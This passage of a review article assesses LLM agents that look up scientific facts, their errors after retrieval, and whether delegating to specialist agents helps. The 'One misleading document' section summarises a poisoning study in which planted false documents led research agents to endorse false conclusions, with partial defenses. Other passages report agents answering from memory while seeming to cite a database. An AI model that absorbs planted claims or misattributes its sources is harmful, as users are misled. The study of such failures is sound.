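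The bulk moduli raise a similar doubt. In a sample answer, LLaMP gave 295.6 GPa for iron, while GPT-3.5 recalled 170, which is about what laboratory measurements show for ordinary iron. LLaMP's record probably describes another crystal form, because its answer lists two standard averages for iron that differ slightly (296.0 and 295.2), and these should be equal in a cubic crystal such as ordinary iron. Across the ten metals in this sample, chromium, manganese and iron account for nearly four fifths of the total disagreement between the two answers. Chiang and colleagues attribute the models' large deviations on these three metals to low-quality data online, but for iron at least, the recalled value was more accurate than the retrieved one.

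LLaMP's source for bulk moduli is also the answer key, so a perfect lookup would have no error. Its remaining error of 14.6 GPa must therefore come from the lookup itself, for example from choosing a different record for the metal or from answering without a query.

The genetics test has a milder form of the same circularity, since GeneTuring takes its gene aliases from NCBI, which GeneGPT queries. But a gene's official symbol is a convention, so an authoritative list of symbols is correct more or less by definition. A bulk modulus is a measurable physical property, and calculated values in a database can be wrong. Agreement with the database is therefore good evidence that a symbol or identifier is correct, but much weaker evidence for a calculated property.

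### Recall and lookup in newer models

These early systems used models that are now several generations old, but models up to 2025 show little sign of having closed the gap on gene facts by remembering more. *SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested what 27 models could recall about human genes without lookup. GPT-5 chose the right chromosome from a list of options 53.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than the older GPT-4o (56.2 percent). GPT-5 did much better on gene synonyms (83.9 percent), perhaps because names often contain clues. Across the models, accuracy was substantially lower for genes that few papers discuss.

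The 2025 version of GeneTuring, described in *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, tested GPT-4o from memory, with web access, and connected to NCBI's query services in a system called SeqSnap. GPT-4o got 99 percent of gene name conversions wrong from memory and 99 percent right with web access. Web access barely changed its results on SNPs, probably because few web pages mention a rare variant. SeqSnap answered every question about SNP locations and associated genes correctly. It also located human DNA sequences with 92 percent accuracy; without the database, GPT-4o scored close to zero or declined to answer.

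However, GPT-4o with web access, rather than the database, had the best scores on gene aliases and gene locations. SeqSnap still gave many false answers when converting gene names.

More recent systems score close to the maximum on the nine tasks used to test GeneGPT. *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Abedini, Shami and Silvello, 2026) reports an average of 0.93 for a multi-agent system. *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)* (Hong and Trejo Banos, 2025) reports 98 percent with its best model, and between 85 and 97 percent with small models of 3 to 10 billion parameters. GeneGPT scored 83 percent with a model that was probably well over ten times larger than these small models.

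The small models succeeded because they only had to identify the kind of question and fill in details such as the gene's name. Ordinary code sent the queries, following a plan written for each kind of question. Hong and Trejo Banos also wrote a version with no language model, which compares the question with stored examples and builds the query from the closest match. If a program can answer the benchmark this way, a high score mostly shows that the system can recognize nine kinds of question, and real users' questions are more varied.

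A model with web access can also find a public benchmark's exact questions and answers online, so Hong and Trejo Banos had to forbid web search when they tested recall. This probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's success on gene names with web access, since a model that had found the answers would presumably have got the SNP questions right too.

### Harder questions and smaller gains

Tools help less on tasks that need several steps. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 259 tasks in physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences, with and without a collection of 1,780 scientific tools. A task counted as solved only if the model answered all its parts correctly. With tools, GPT-5's success rate rose from 32.3 to 41.3 percent and Claude Sonnet 4's from 22.4 to 35.9 percent. The average over all models rose from 23.3 to 28.3 percent, but a version of Gemini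 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning did not improve.

These figures mix lookup with calculation, because many of the tools compute a result without consulting a database. The differences between subjects are more informative. The average gain was 8.4 percentage points in the life sciences and 2.5 points in physics. Shen and colleagues found that many life-science tasks need database queries or specialized calculations. However, the life-science figure comes from only 32 tasks. The selection of tasks also favours tools, because Shen and colleagues dropped any task that four leading models solved more than half the time on average.

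Making more tool calls didn't reliably help. GPT-5 made about 3.4 calls per task, while a small Qwen model made 16.6 and solved only 23.4 percent of the tasks. Weaker models often repeated nearly the same call without getting new information.

*SciExplore* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separates questions about databases from questions about papers. Experts wrote 103 tasks and kept only those that annotators with a search engine couldn't solve in ten minutes. The 39 database tasks describe the target indirectly, through its properties and its links to other records, so nobody can type in its name. The paper compares the percentage scores of models alone, the same models with web search, and "deep research" agents, which plan and run many searches before answering.

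| Task | GPT-5.1 alone | GPT-5.1 with search | Gemini 3 Pro alone | Gemini 3 Pro with search | Best deep research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fact by moving through database records | 17.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 33.3 | 43.6 |
| Identify a paper from a vague description | 9.4 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 53.1 | 56.3 |
| Restore the missing references in a paragraph | 9.7 | 20.9 | 13.7 | 49.4 | 59.9 |
| Fill in the cells of a table comparing many papers | 8.8 | 12.1 | 16.2 | 23.5 | 30.1 |

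Search helped far more with papers than with databases. With search, Gemini 3 Pro found 17 of the 32 vaguely described papers, up from 4, but completed only 13 of the 39 database tasks, up from 9. GPT-5.1 showed no gain on the database tasks, completing 7 without search and 6 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because the models often guessed the answer from parametric knowledge and then searched for confirmation, whereas a human expert narrows a database search step by step with filters. Guessing first works if the guess is good, but the experts had deliberately chosen obscure targets, for which guesses are usually poor. GPT-5.1 also made fewer than two searches per question on average.

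Deep research agents search much more, and every row's top score in the table came from one of them, though not always the same one. OpenAI's agent had the highest overall score, 49.4 percent, but solved only 9 database tasks, as many as Gemini 3 Pro solved without search. Tongyi DeepResearch, a much smaller open model, solved the most database tasks, with 17.

Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, found the same divide in biology. With web search and code execution, leading models improved substantially at answering questions from papers, patents and clinical trials. Questions about specialized databases remained among the hardest in the benchmark even with those tools. Laurent and colleagues describe the obstacles as complicated schemas, unfamiliar identifiers and several entities with similar names. Models also did very poorly on tasks where they had to fetch a DNA sequence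 themselves, but much better when given the sequence in the prompt or a file.

The models in all these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger ones have appeared since, so the exact scores are probably out of date.

### Which facts still gain from lookup

Looking facts up has the clearest advantage over recall when the facts are arbitrary, rarely discussed and stored in one known place, such as the chromosome of a rare SNP or the bandgap of an uncommon material. Asked for the bandgaps of materials with three or four elements, GPT-4 alone gave no usable answers, while LLaMP answered 95 percent of the time with an average error of 0.182 electronvolts against the database.

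Lookup also helps with facts made up of many exact numbers. When Chiang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for the full set of elastic constants of table salt, it left out several and gave 289 GPa for the first. The database has two entries for the compound, which list 76 and 47 GPa. DNA sequences are an extreme case, because one wrong letter can matter and a model has almost no chance of recalling a long sequence exactly.

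Looking facts up helps less when they are well known. GPT-3 and ChatGPT already did moderately well from memory at deciding whether a gene codes for a protein, and models recall the bandgaps of familiar semiconductors well because researchers have published them for decades. Lookup still gives the reader a source to check, but it may not make the answer more accurate. It can even make the answer less accurate if the database holds calculated values and the literature holds measured ones.

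The type of lookup also matters. Web search works well for names, aliases and papers, which appear on many pages, but it does little for values inside database records, where the system has to send a query with the right identifier and read the right field. The largest remaining gap is for questions that require moving through several such records. Lookup has the most to offer here because the answer exists and a model is unlikely to remember it, but the agents in *SciExplore* and *LABBench2* usually failed to reach the record. Those agents had general tools such as web search, without a ready-made connection to each database, so the results don't show how much better an agent would do with a direct query tool and the database's schema.

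## Errors that remain after retrieval

An agent that reaches the right database can still give a wrong answer. It may pick the wrong record, misread a field, draw the wrong conclusion from a correct value, or add a value from memory. The record itself may also be wrong. The examples in this table use QZT4, the invented gene on chromosome 7.

| Error | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
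| Wrong record | The agent reads the record for the mouse version of the gene | Comparing the record's identifier with the one requested |
| Wrong field or unit | It reports a position from the field for an outdated reference genome | Checking the field and unit against the question |
| Wrong connection | It correctly reads "chromosome 7", then concludes that the gene is on a sex chromosome | Checking the reasoning after the lookup |
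| Recall among retrieved values | It looks up the chromosome but supplies the gene's length from memory | Matching every value in the answer to a tool result |
| Wrong source | The record itself gives chromosome 11 | Comparing the record with an independent source |

### Wrong records, fields and connections

A valid query can still fetch the wrong record, as when LLaMP reported the stiffness of the wrong silicon compounds. Chiang and colleagues also describe sorting errors. The database sorts from lowest to highest unless a minus sign precedes the field name, and models sometimes get the sign wrong. A request for the five lowest formation energies then returns the five highest.

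Similar field names also cause errors, as when GPT-3.5 requested total magnetization instead of magnetization per formula unit. Sign conventions are another source of error. In one sample answer, LLaMP apparently copied decomposition enthalpies correctly but reversed their meaning. These values compare a compound's energy with that of the products it would break down into, and LLaMP interpreted the negative values for boron nitride and two other compounds to mean that breaking down releases energy. In the database, a negative value seems to mean that breaking down would absorb energy. Another sample answer gives boron nitride's lowest decomposition enthalpy as −1.41 electronvolts (eV) per atom, the same as its formation energy, and a negative formation energy means that a compound is more stable than its elements.

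A system can retrieve correct data and still use it wrongly. Chiang and colleagues asked LLaMP to insert a lithium atom into a silicon crystal at a tetrahedral site, a gap surrounded by four silicon atoms. LLaMP retrieved a crystal with the right volume from the Materials Project database but put the lithium at the wrong site, with coordinates (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). GPT-3.5, without the database, chose the same coordinates and made the crystal's volume 66 percent too large, but it got the site right because its crystal had a silicon atom at the origin. The Materials Project puts the origin elsewhere, so the same coordinates mark a different kind of gap in LLaMP's crystal.

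### A bandgap that probably came from memory

LLaMP's answer of 1.12 eV for silicon's bandgap can be checked against the Materials Project's methods of calculation. Materials Project's *Electronic Structure* explains that the database's band structures come only from two closely related methods, GGA and GGA+U. In an internal test on 237 compounds, the computed gaps were too low by an average factor of 1.6. Dividing 1.12 by 1.6 gives 0.70 eV. Similar calculations elsewhere give even lower values for silicon. Materials Cloud, another database of computed properties, lists 0.574 eV, and results for the simulation program OpenMX range from 0.52 to 0.54 eV. The measured gap is 1.17 eV.

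The rest of the sample answer fits the same explanation. It covers ten materials, and seven of its values are within 0.03 eV of those GPT-3.5 recalled without a database. The ten values average 2.27 eV, so a shortfall of 40 percent would put the database values about 0.9 eV lower on average. In the scored test of ten common compounds, GPT-4's recalled gaps differed from the database values by a similar amount, 0.978 eV. LLaMP matched the database exactly in that test, so it evidently could look these gaps up, but it probably didn't do so for the sample answer.

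This is an inference from the database's methods and the pattern of values. LLaMP can also search Wikipedia, where it could have found measured gaps. The published answer doesn't include the tool calls that would show where the values came from. In either case, they probably didn't come from the Materials Project.

For a question about real silicon, the recalled band gap of 1.12 eV is the better answer, but mixing it with retrieved values can cause errors. Suppose LLaMP looks up a less familiar material and finds a computed gap of 1.0 eV. The material appears to have a smaller gap than silicon, but its measured gap is probably nearer 1.6 eV. The comparison is wrong because it sets a measured value against a computed one, though each is reasonable on its own. A gate that blocks values with no matching tool result would have stopped the recalled value.

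### Faithful answers from a misleading source

If LLaMP had looked up silicon and reported a bandgap of about 0.6 eV, its answer would have been faithful to its source and traceable, but still misleading to anyone choosing a material for a device. The error comes from density functional theory, which the Materials Project uses to compute bandgaps. The theory describes a material in its lowest-energy state, whereas a bandgap concerns electrons that have moved to higher energies. For some known insulators, the computed gap is zero, as if they were metals.

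Materials Project found that its computed band gaps were too small by an average factor of 1.6, and that an average error of 0.6 eV remained even after correcting for this. It advises readers in its documentation to interpret computed gaps with caution, but a specialist that fetches only the number may never read that advice. The answer should at least state that the value is computed and name the method.

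Databases also contain ordinary mistakes. In the materials science forum post *(Bug in the DB?) Band gap for mp-1211100 became 0*, SiLiKhon reported that the material's listed band gap had changed from 6.14 eV to zero, and suspected a November 2024 update that had corrected the labels on 21,144 calculations. The Materials Project's documentation now uses the same material to show how to check a suspicious zero, and recomputing the gap from the underlying data gives 5.84 eV. An agent that faithfully reported the zero would have described an insulator as a metal, and asking a second agent wouldn't have helped if it used the same record.

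### How often the evidence is right but the answer is wrong

In *Tracing the Cascade* (August 2026), Feng, Miao and colleagues used their evaluation framework, SCHEMA, to measure how often these errors occur in an agent that runs Intern-S1-Pro and can search papers and the web. They gave the agent 346 questions about proteins, and it failed on 141. It gave a wrong answer in 110 of those runs, got stuck in a loop of tool calls in 29, and gave no answer in two.

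For 68 of the 110 wrong answers, the agent had found the right evidence but failed to link it properly to the question. False facts caused another 36. Better access to sources would therefore not have fixed the most common failure in this test. The errors also clustered by subject, and nearly half of the false claims concerned enzymes and catalysis.

Feng and colleagues then compared ten models on a larger test. They used published papers to build a graph in which concepts such as proteins, drugs and diseases are linked by reported relationships, and generated 800 questions about proteins and 495 about pathology. All ten models had the same search tools. To assess the reasoning as well as the answers, a judge model scored each factual claim in a run as 0 if the evidence supported it, 1 if the evidence refuted it, and 0.5 if the evidence did neither. The severity of a run's errors is the weighted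 average

HSʷ = Σ w·ρ / Σ w, with w = 1 + log(1 + d)

where ρ is a claim's score and d is the number of links its concept has in the graph. A claim about a concept outside the graph has a weight of 1. Suppose a run contains a refuted claim about a protein with 20 links and a supported claim about something outside the graph. With natural logarithms, the weights are about 4.04 and 1, so the severity is 4.04/5.04, or 0.80. The unweighted average would be 0.50. The weighting reflects the idea that an error about a central concept can spoil more of the reasoning that follows.

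| Model | Accuracy, proteins | Severity, proteins | Accuracy, pathology | Severity, pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.747 | 0.326 | 0.529 | 0.326 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.739 | 0.303 | 0.677 | 0.407 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.600 | 0.296 | 0.588 | 0.291 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.592 | 0.268 | 0.609 | 0.287 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.591 | 0.362 | 0.675 | 0.408 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.554 | 0.352 | 0.658 | 0.434 |
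| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.546 | 0.277 | 0.555 | 0.432 |
| GPT-4o | 0.482 | 0.290 | 0.418 | 0.323 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 0.428 | 0.262 | 0.489 | 0.343 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.299 | 0.309 | 0.595 | 0.375 |

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how severe its errors are. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered almost the same share of protein questions correctly, but DeepSeek's errors were considerably more severe. Across the ten models, the correlation between accuracy and error severity is about 0.24 for proteins and 0.47 for pathology. If anything, more accurate models made more severe errors, although with only ten models either correlation could be due to chance.

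Feng and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. That may well be true, but these scores are weak evidence for it, because by default the method scores only runs that gave a wrong answer. The table therefore probably compares how badly the models reasoned when they failed. A strong model fails mostly on hard questions, which could make its failures look worse than a weak model's.

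The same test produced a surprising result about partial context. Six of the ten models did worse on questions that the graph covered partly than on questions it covered well or not at all. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy fell from 0.63 on well-covered questions to 0.16 on partly covered ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that incomplete evidence makes a model overconfident, whereas a model with no such evidence falls back on memory or a broad search. (Qwen3.6-Plus simply got worse as coverage fell, from 0.69 to 0.53 to 0.43.)

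However, the three groups contain different questions, so coverage may not be the cause. The mix of formats probably differs too. If the groups match the benchmark's three tiers of concept importance, essays make up 36 percent of the middle group and 24 and 27 percent of the others. Scores in this test depend heavily on format. The models averaged 64.5 percent when choosing the best-supported of four claims, but only 37.5 percent, worse than guessing, when judging whether a single claim was supported. Asking the same question with all, some and none of the evidence would be a better test of partial context.

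### Errors in long research runs

A deep research agent may read dozens of documents before it writes, which gives it more chances to lose or distort evidence. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) checked the individual claims in runs by six such systems, including those of OpenAI and Google. Between 10 and 15 percent of the claims had no support in anything the system had retrieved. Another 7 to 21 percent cited a document that didn't support them, even though another retrieved document did. Zhan and colleagues chose most of the 100 tasks because other agents had hallucinated on them, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

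The systems also ignored useful evidence. Zhan and colleagues grouped retrieved passages by content and compared groups that were about equally relevant to the question. The systems ignored 84 percent of the small groups and 74 percent of the large ones, so they were more likely to miss information that few passages repeated. They may therefore be prone to missing scientific facts that appear in only one paper. The systems also used early findings more than later ones, even when the later ones were more relevant.

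Some systems failed to detect when a question had no answer. Zhan and colleagues altered 25 answerable questions so that nothing could satisfy all their conditions. Google's Gemini rejected none of them. Salesforce's open-source system rejected 80 percent, but it also failed to answer any of the 25 answerable questions in the test, so it did not distinguish well between the two kinds. To decide reliably when to try another source, a supervisor needs a specialist that can both answer answerable questions and reject unanswerable ones.

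### One misleading document

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested what happens when the retrieved material is false. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and generated documents that argued for it. They inserted these documents into the search results of two open-source research systems, each running three different models. No report endorsed the false conclusion without the documents, but 54.7 percent did when a single one was inserted. Adding more made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61.0 percent with three.

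Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models, including the three used inside the research systems, had each classified as misleading after searching for evidence. Those three models could recognize the documents as misleading when that was their only task, but they often accepted the false conclusion when they encountered it during a longer task.

In the main setting, with three documents, the false conclusion got into 61.0 percent of reports when the documents looked like scientific papers and 37.5 percent when they looked like social media posts. A document's position in the search results made little difference. The rate was 40.5 percent when the documents arrived before the research began, 44.2 percent when they arrived during it, and 85.5 percent when they arrived just before the system wrote its report, presumably because no later research could then contradict or displace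 the falsehood.

The effect of timing that Zhu and colleagues found is a concern for delegation, though they didn't test delegation itself. A supervisor often writes its answer soon after receiving the last specialist's report, so a false claim in that report may arrive when the system is most likely to accept it. The risk is greatest for specialists that search papers or the web, because more people can add documents there than to a curated database.

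### How much checking can repair

Better models and checks can fix some of these errors. When Chiang and colleagues ran LLaMP with GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5, its average error on magnetization fell from 1.896 to 0.045, probably because GPT-4 requested the right field. Software can also catch many wrong records by comparing identifiers, without using a language model.

Wrong connections are harder to fix because the retrieved values are correct. Feng and colleagues tried to repair all 141 failed runs from their first test, using a method with three steps:

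1. **Find the false claims.** One agent lists the claims in the failed run and checks them against papers and the web. It keeps those that several independent sources refute, along with a correction for each.
2. **Edit the run.** Another agent picks the claims most likely to have caused the failure and replaces them with the corrections, leaving the rest of the run unchanged. The new text invites the original agent to reconsider but must not name an answer.
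3. **Continue from the edit.** The original agent resumes with its earlier steps and memory frozen. If it now answers correctly, the method counts the edited claims as the cause of the failure. If not, it tries other claims until it runs out of attempts.

| Failure | Runs repaired | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong connection | 33 of 68 | 48.5% |
| False fact | 13 of 36 | 36.1% |
| Answer didn't address the question | 4 of 4 | 100% |
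| Constraint error | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Loop of tool calls | 12 of 29 | 41.4% |
| No answer | 1 of 2 | 50.0% |
| All failures | 65 of 141 | 46.1% |

Nearly half of the failures were repairable, including nearly half of the wrong connections. False facts were harder to repair, perhaps because later steps relied on them. Repairs almost never worked for rarely mentioned concepts, although each such concept accounted for only a few cases.

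The true effect of the corrections is probably smaller than 46 percent. Feng and colleagues don't report what happens when the agent simply tries again without a correction, and the edited text also includes a statement that the agent's earlier reasoning was unsupported. An agent that got a six-option question wrong and picked one of the other five options at random on each retry would be right 20 percent of the time after one retry and 49 percent of the time after three. The method also uses the correct answer to decide which runs need repair and when to stop, and a scientist asking a new question doesn't have that answer.

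Checks that don't depend on knowing the answer helped less consistently. Zhu and colleagues tried two defenses on one of their research systems, whose reports had endorsed the false conclusion 60 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the model. Instructing the system to verify its evidence reduced this to between 37 and 57 percent, and having a second agent check the finished report reduced it to between 20 and 58 percent. With both defenses, the range was 15 to 62 percent, and for one model the combination worked worse than either defense alone. The checking agent searched the same collection, including the misleading documents, so it could find the false claim again and treat that as confirmation.

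A targeted repair also requires finding the step that went wrong. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 693 agent runs, and human annotators marked the earliest step in each failed run whose correction would have led to the right answer. The best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified that step 41.1 percent of the time. For errors in using tools, such as a wrong argument in a query, its accuracy was only 14.6 percent, and the five proprietary models averaged 11.6 percent, compared with 7.2 percent for random guessing. Liu and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by removing every run on which four models had agreed, and the annotators themselves initially agreed on the step only 77.9 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but a query with a wrong argument can look normal and return a valid result, so a model that rereads the run may not detect the error.

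## Delegation tested on scientific tasks

The second premise in the argument for delegation is that a specialist looks up facts more reliably than a single agent with every tool. Testing this requires comparing the specialist with a single agent that can query the same sources.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of delegation gives both systems the same model, tools, sources and scoring, and changes only how the work is divided. A difference in any of those four could affect the results by itself. A newer model may fill in queries better, an extra database may hold answers that the first one lacks, and a lenient scoring rule may give credit for near misses.

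Both systems also need the same limits on time and tool calls and equally careful instructions, since developers tend to spend longer on the system they are proposing than on the baseline. The questions have to give delegation a chance to help, for example by requiring several databases or the use of one result to form the next query. If each question needs only one record from one obvious source, there is little work to divide.

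LLaMP's published results don't meet this standard, because they include no score for a single agent with access to the Materials Project.

### The closest match to a fair test

*Dingent* (Kong, Bei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It presents a framework for building question-answering systems out of separate assistants, each with its own database tools and instructions. The paper compares this approach with a single assistant on 55 questions about two databases: iDog, which covers dog breeds and diseases, and BioKA, which lists biomarkers in several species. Both systems used gpt-5.6-luna and the same database copies and query tools. Each answered every question three times, and two reviewers scored the answers with the systems' names removed.

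| Outcome | Dingent | Single assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 99 | 104 |
| Partially correct | 14 | 28 |
| Wrong answer | 34 | 30 |
| Run failed or broke a limit | 18 | 3 |
| Total | 165 | 165 |

The single assistant was fully correct 63 percent of the time, and Dingent 60 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 14 points in the single assistant's favor to 8 points in Dingent's, so either could still have a worthwhile advantage. Narrowing the interval from about 11 points on each side to 5 would require roughly 275 questions of the same kind.

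Runs that broke a limit account for much of the difference. Each run could make at most four calls to the model and three to tools, and a handoff counted as a tool call, so a Dingent run with one handoff had only two tool calls left for the databases. Dingent's software also checked the limits only after a run ended, while the single assistant's software enforced the call limits during the run. Among runs that finished within the limits, Dingent was fully correct in 67 percent and the single assistant in 64 percent. This comparison probably favors Dingent, because the excluded runs may well have been on harder questions.

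Even with identical limits, this would be a test of easy lookups. No question required the system to use one database result to form the next query, and with only two databases, a wrong first choice added just one more call to the model. Assistants later in the chain could also read the earlier tool results directly, whereas LLaMP's supervisor sees only a report. For simple questions like these, splitting the work shows no sign of improving accuracy, and Dingent used about 75 percent more tokens.

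### Genetics questions

Genetics has a longer line of comparisons, because several groups have tried to improve on GeneGPT, the single agent that queries NCBI's databases. The multi-agent system built by Abedini and colleagues, GenomAgent, scored 0.93 on the nine GeneTuring tasks, against 0.83 for the best version of GeneGPT. It did so at about a fifth of the reported cost, $2.11 instead of $10.06. (The costs listed for GeneGPT's four groups of tasks add up to only $7.56, so the saving may be a little smaller.)

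GenomAgent has one agent that identifies the type of question, another that queries several databases in parallel, others that extract the useful parts of long responses, and a final one that combines the results. Its agents specialize more by stage of the process than by source.

Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the gain to particular choices in the architecture without an ablation, a test that removes or changes one part of a system at a time. The GeneGPT scores they report match the ones originally published, which came from the discontinued model Codex. GenomAgent also consults two sources that GeneGPT didn't use, the official register of human gene names and the UCSC genome browser.

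The same paper contains a better baseline. Abedini and colleagues rebuilt the single-agent version of GeneGPT, which uses the ReAct loop, with the newer model GPT-4o-mini. Its average score over the nine tasks rose from 0.54 to 0.78 with no additional agents. Besides changing the model, they used newer software to run the loop and removed a limit on the length of database responses.

| Tasks | GeneGPT, as published | Rebuilt single agent | GenomAgent |
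|---|---|---|---|
| Gene names (2 tasks) | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Genomic locations (3 tasks) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Gene functions (2 tasks) | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| DNA sequences (2 tasks) | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Average over the nine tasks | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

The rebuilt agent nearly matched GenomAgent on gene functions. About three fifths of the total gap between the two agents comes from the two tasks on DNA sequences, where Abedini and colleagues also changed the scoring. They gave GenomAgent partial credit for nearly correct positions and accepted more names for each species, but the rebuilt agent's scores apparently predate those changes. They credit the large gain on DNA sequences to the additional sources and the partial scoring.

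They also rebuilt a second version of GeneGPT, which keeps the original mechanism of stopping the model at an arrow to send each query. With GPT-4o-mini, its average fell from 0.78 to 0.67 because the model often failed to write queries in the expected format and got stuck in a loop. Two single agents with the same model and databases therefore differed by about 0.10, which is also GenomAgent's margin over the published GeneGPT. Details of how the software handles a tool call can evidently matter as much as the number of agents.

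Chen, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2025), in *Beyond GeneGPT*, better isolate the effect of dividing the work, because they improved a single agent's instructions before building a team of agents from the same family of models. The team, OpenBioLLM, is divided largely by source. A router chooses among three tool agents, one for NCBI's records, one for matching DNA sequences and one for web search. An evaluator then checks whether the evidence is sufficient, and a generator writes the answer.

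The tests used GeneTuring and GeneHop, which has three sets of 50 questions that need several lookups in a row. The table gives model sizes in billions of parameters. For teams, the first number is the size of the model that routes, evaluates and writes, and the second is the size of the tool agents' model.

| Task | Single agent, 32 | Single agent, 72 | Team, 32 and 32 | Team, 32 and 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
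| GeneTuring, average | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| GeneHop: find an SNP's gene and describe its function | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| GeneHop: locate the genes linked to a disease | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| GeneHop: list the aliases of a gene, given a DNA sequence | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| GeneHop, average | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

On GeneTuring's single lookups, switching from one agent to a team of the same size raised the score by 0.010, or four or five of the 450 questions. On GeneHop, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.79, but the effect varied widely by task. The team did worse on SNPs, and most of its advantage came from locating disease genes, which requires finding the disease's record, then its genes, then each gene's position. The single agent got 41 of these 50 questions wrong and scored 0.17, while the team scored 0.69. A single agent can do much better,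 since GeneGPT scored 0.67 on the same questions.

The team had other advantages that a single agent could also have been given. The team could search the web, and its software automatically filled in standard settings, such as sorting results by relevance, and skipped requests an agent had already made.

On GeneTuring, the single agent's prompt affected its score far more than replacing it with a team of agents did. Cutting the 32-billion-parameter model's prompt down to two worked examples reduced its score from 0.838 to 0.467. If Chen and colleagues had used that shorter prompt for their baseline, the team of agents would have appeared to score 0.38 higher than the single agent instead of 0.01 higher.

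They also sorted the errors of the team with the smaller tool agents. On GeneTuring, they attributed 81 of 96 errors to sources that didn't return enough information, which no division of labor can fix. On GeneHop, 26 of 38 errors were wrong arguments in a query, and only one came from choosing the wrong tool. The team almost always chose correctly among its three tools, but the tool agents still made mistakes when filling in queries, where a specialist's narrower focus is supposed to help most.

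The smaller tool agents did better on GeneHop than the larger ones. Chen and colleagues found that the larger model skipped steps, such as by trying to read both the genes and their positions from a disease's summary record, while the smaller one completed every step. The team of agents also had average response times 51 percent lower than the single agent's on GeneTuring and 40 percent lower on GeneHop, which Chen and colleagues attribute to shorter prompts.

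### Agents that challenge one another

In the largest comparison for drug targets, *Natural language querying of biological databases with large language models* (2026), Makarov, Stroganov and colleagues tested 21 strategies for turning plain-language questions into queries of Open Targets data. They used five models, from the small open-mistral-7b to OpenAI's o1. The work was part of a project of the Pistoia Alliance, a life-science industry group.

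Simply asking a model to write the query almost always failed on complex questions, even when the prompt included the full schema. Templates, which are prewritten queries with blanks to fill in, were 100 percent accurate, but they are hard to extend because people have to write new ones for each source. Multi-agent strategies were 83 to 98 percent accurate on complex questions with o1, the best model. Makarov and colleagues conclude that combining such agents with fixed queries for simple retrieval gives the best balance of accuracy and flexibility.

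However, these agents challenge one another's outputs and interact with a human user, rather than each handling a different source. The result is therefore evidence that criticism and clarification help, and some of the accuracy may come from the person. The largest remaining source of error was entity recognition, or working out what a name refers to, such as reading "ALS" as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. A user can clear up that ambiguity in one reply, but a specialist agent may do no better than a single agent, because it receives the same ambiguous name from its supervisor, perhaps with less of the surrounding conversation.

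Tests on well-known drug targets have another weakness. Pistoia Alliance's *Large Language Models in Life Sciences* reports that models sometimes tried to answer from what they had learned in training instead of writing a query, which can contaminate the results. A system could then get credit for a lookup it never made. A fair test should therefore check the query log as well as the answer.

The Alliance also found that giving models an automatically generated schema didn't help much. *TogoMCP* describes a more successful approach. A separate step first converts names into database identifiers, and when the model handles a query, it receives a short file describing the structure and meaning of each database it needs. On 50 questions covering 23 life-science databases, this system did far better than an unaided model. In an ablation, the description files contributed more to the average score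 than any other component.

The comparison with the unaided baseline holds only the model constant, so the overall gain mostly shows that lookup helps. The ablation tests delegation more directly. One reason to use specialists is that each needs to read only its own schema, but a single agent that loads descriptions as needed gets much of the same benefit.

Fixed settings can also replace some of a specialist's work. The agent in *Large Language Model Agent for Modular Task Execution in Drug Discovery* searches only for human proteins in the protein database UniProt, so it doesn't fetch the mouse version of a protein by mistake.

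### Questions about research papers

*PaperArena* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models both as single agents and in teams, with the same tools, questions and scoring. The 784 questions are about recent AI papers and require steps such as reading a chart, following a citation or querying a database of conference papers. The single agent uses the ReAct loop. In the team, a manager plans the work and assigns parts of it to workers, each with its own context window.

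| Model | Single agent (% correct) | Team (% correct) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.1 | 38.8 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.2 | 36.7 | 2.6 |
| o4-mini-high | 33.9 | 37.4 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.6 | 34.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 30.0 | 34.3 | 4.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 27.2 | 30.7 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.6 | 29.3 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 23.5 | 28.8 | 5.4 |
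| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 22.3 | 26.3 | 4.0 |

All nine models did better in a team, which makes this the most consistent result in favor of dividing the work. The gains were modest, though, and smaller for stronger models. The three best single agents gained 2.9 points on average, and the other six gained 4.3. Human experts scored 83.5 percent on a subset of the questions, far higher than even the best team.

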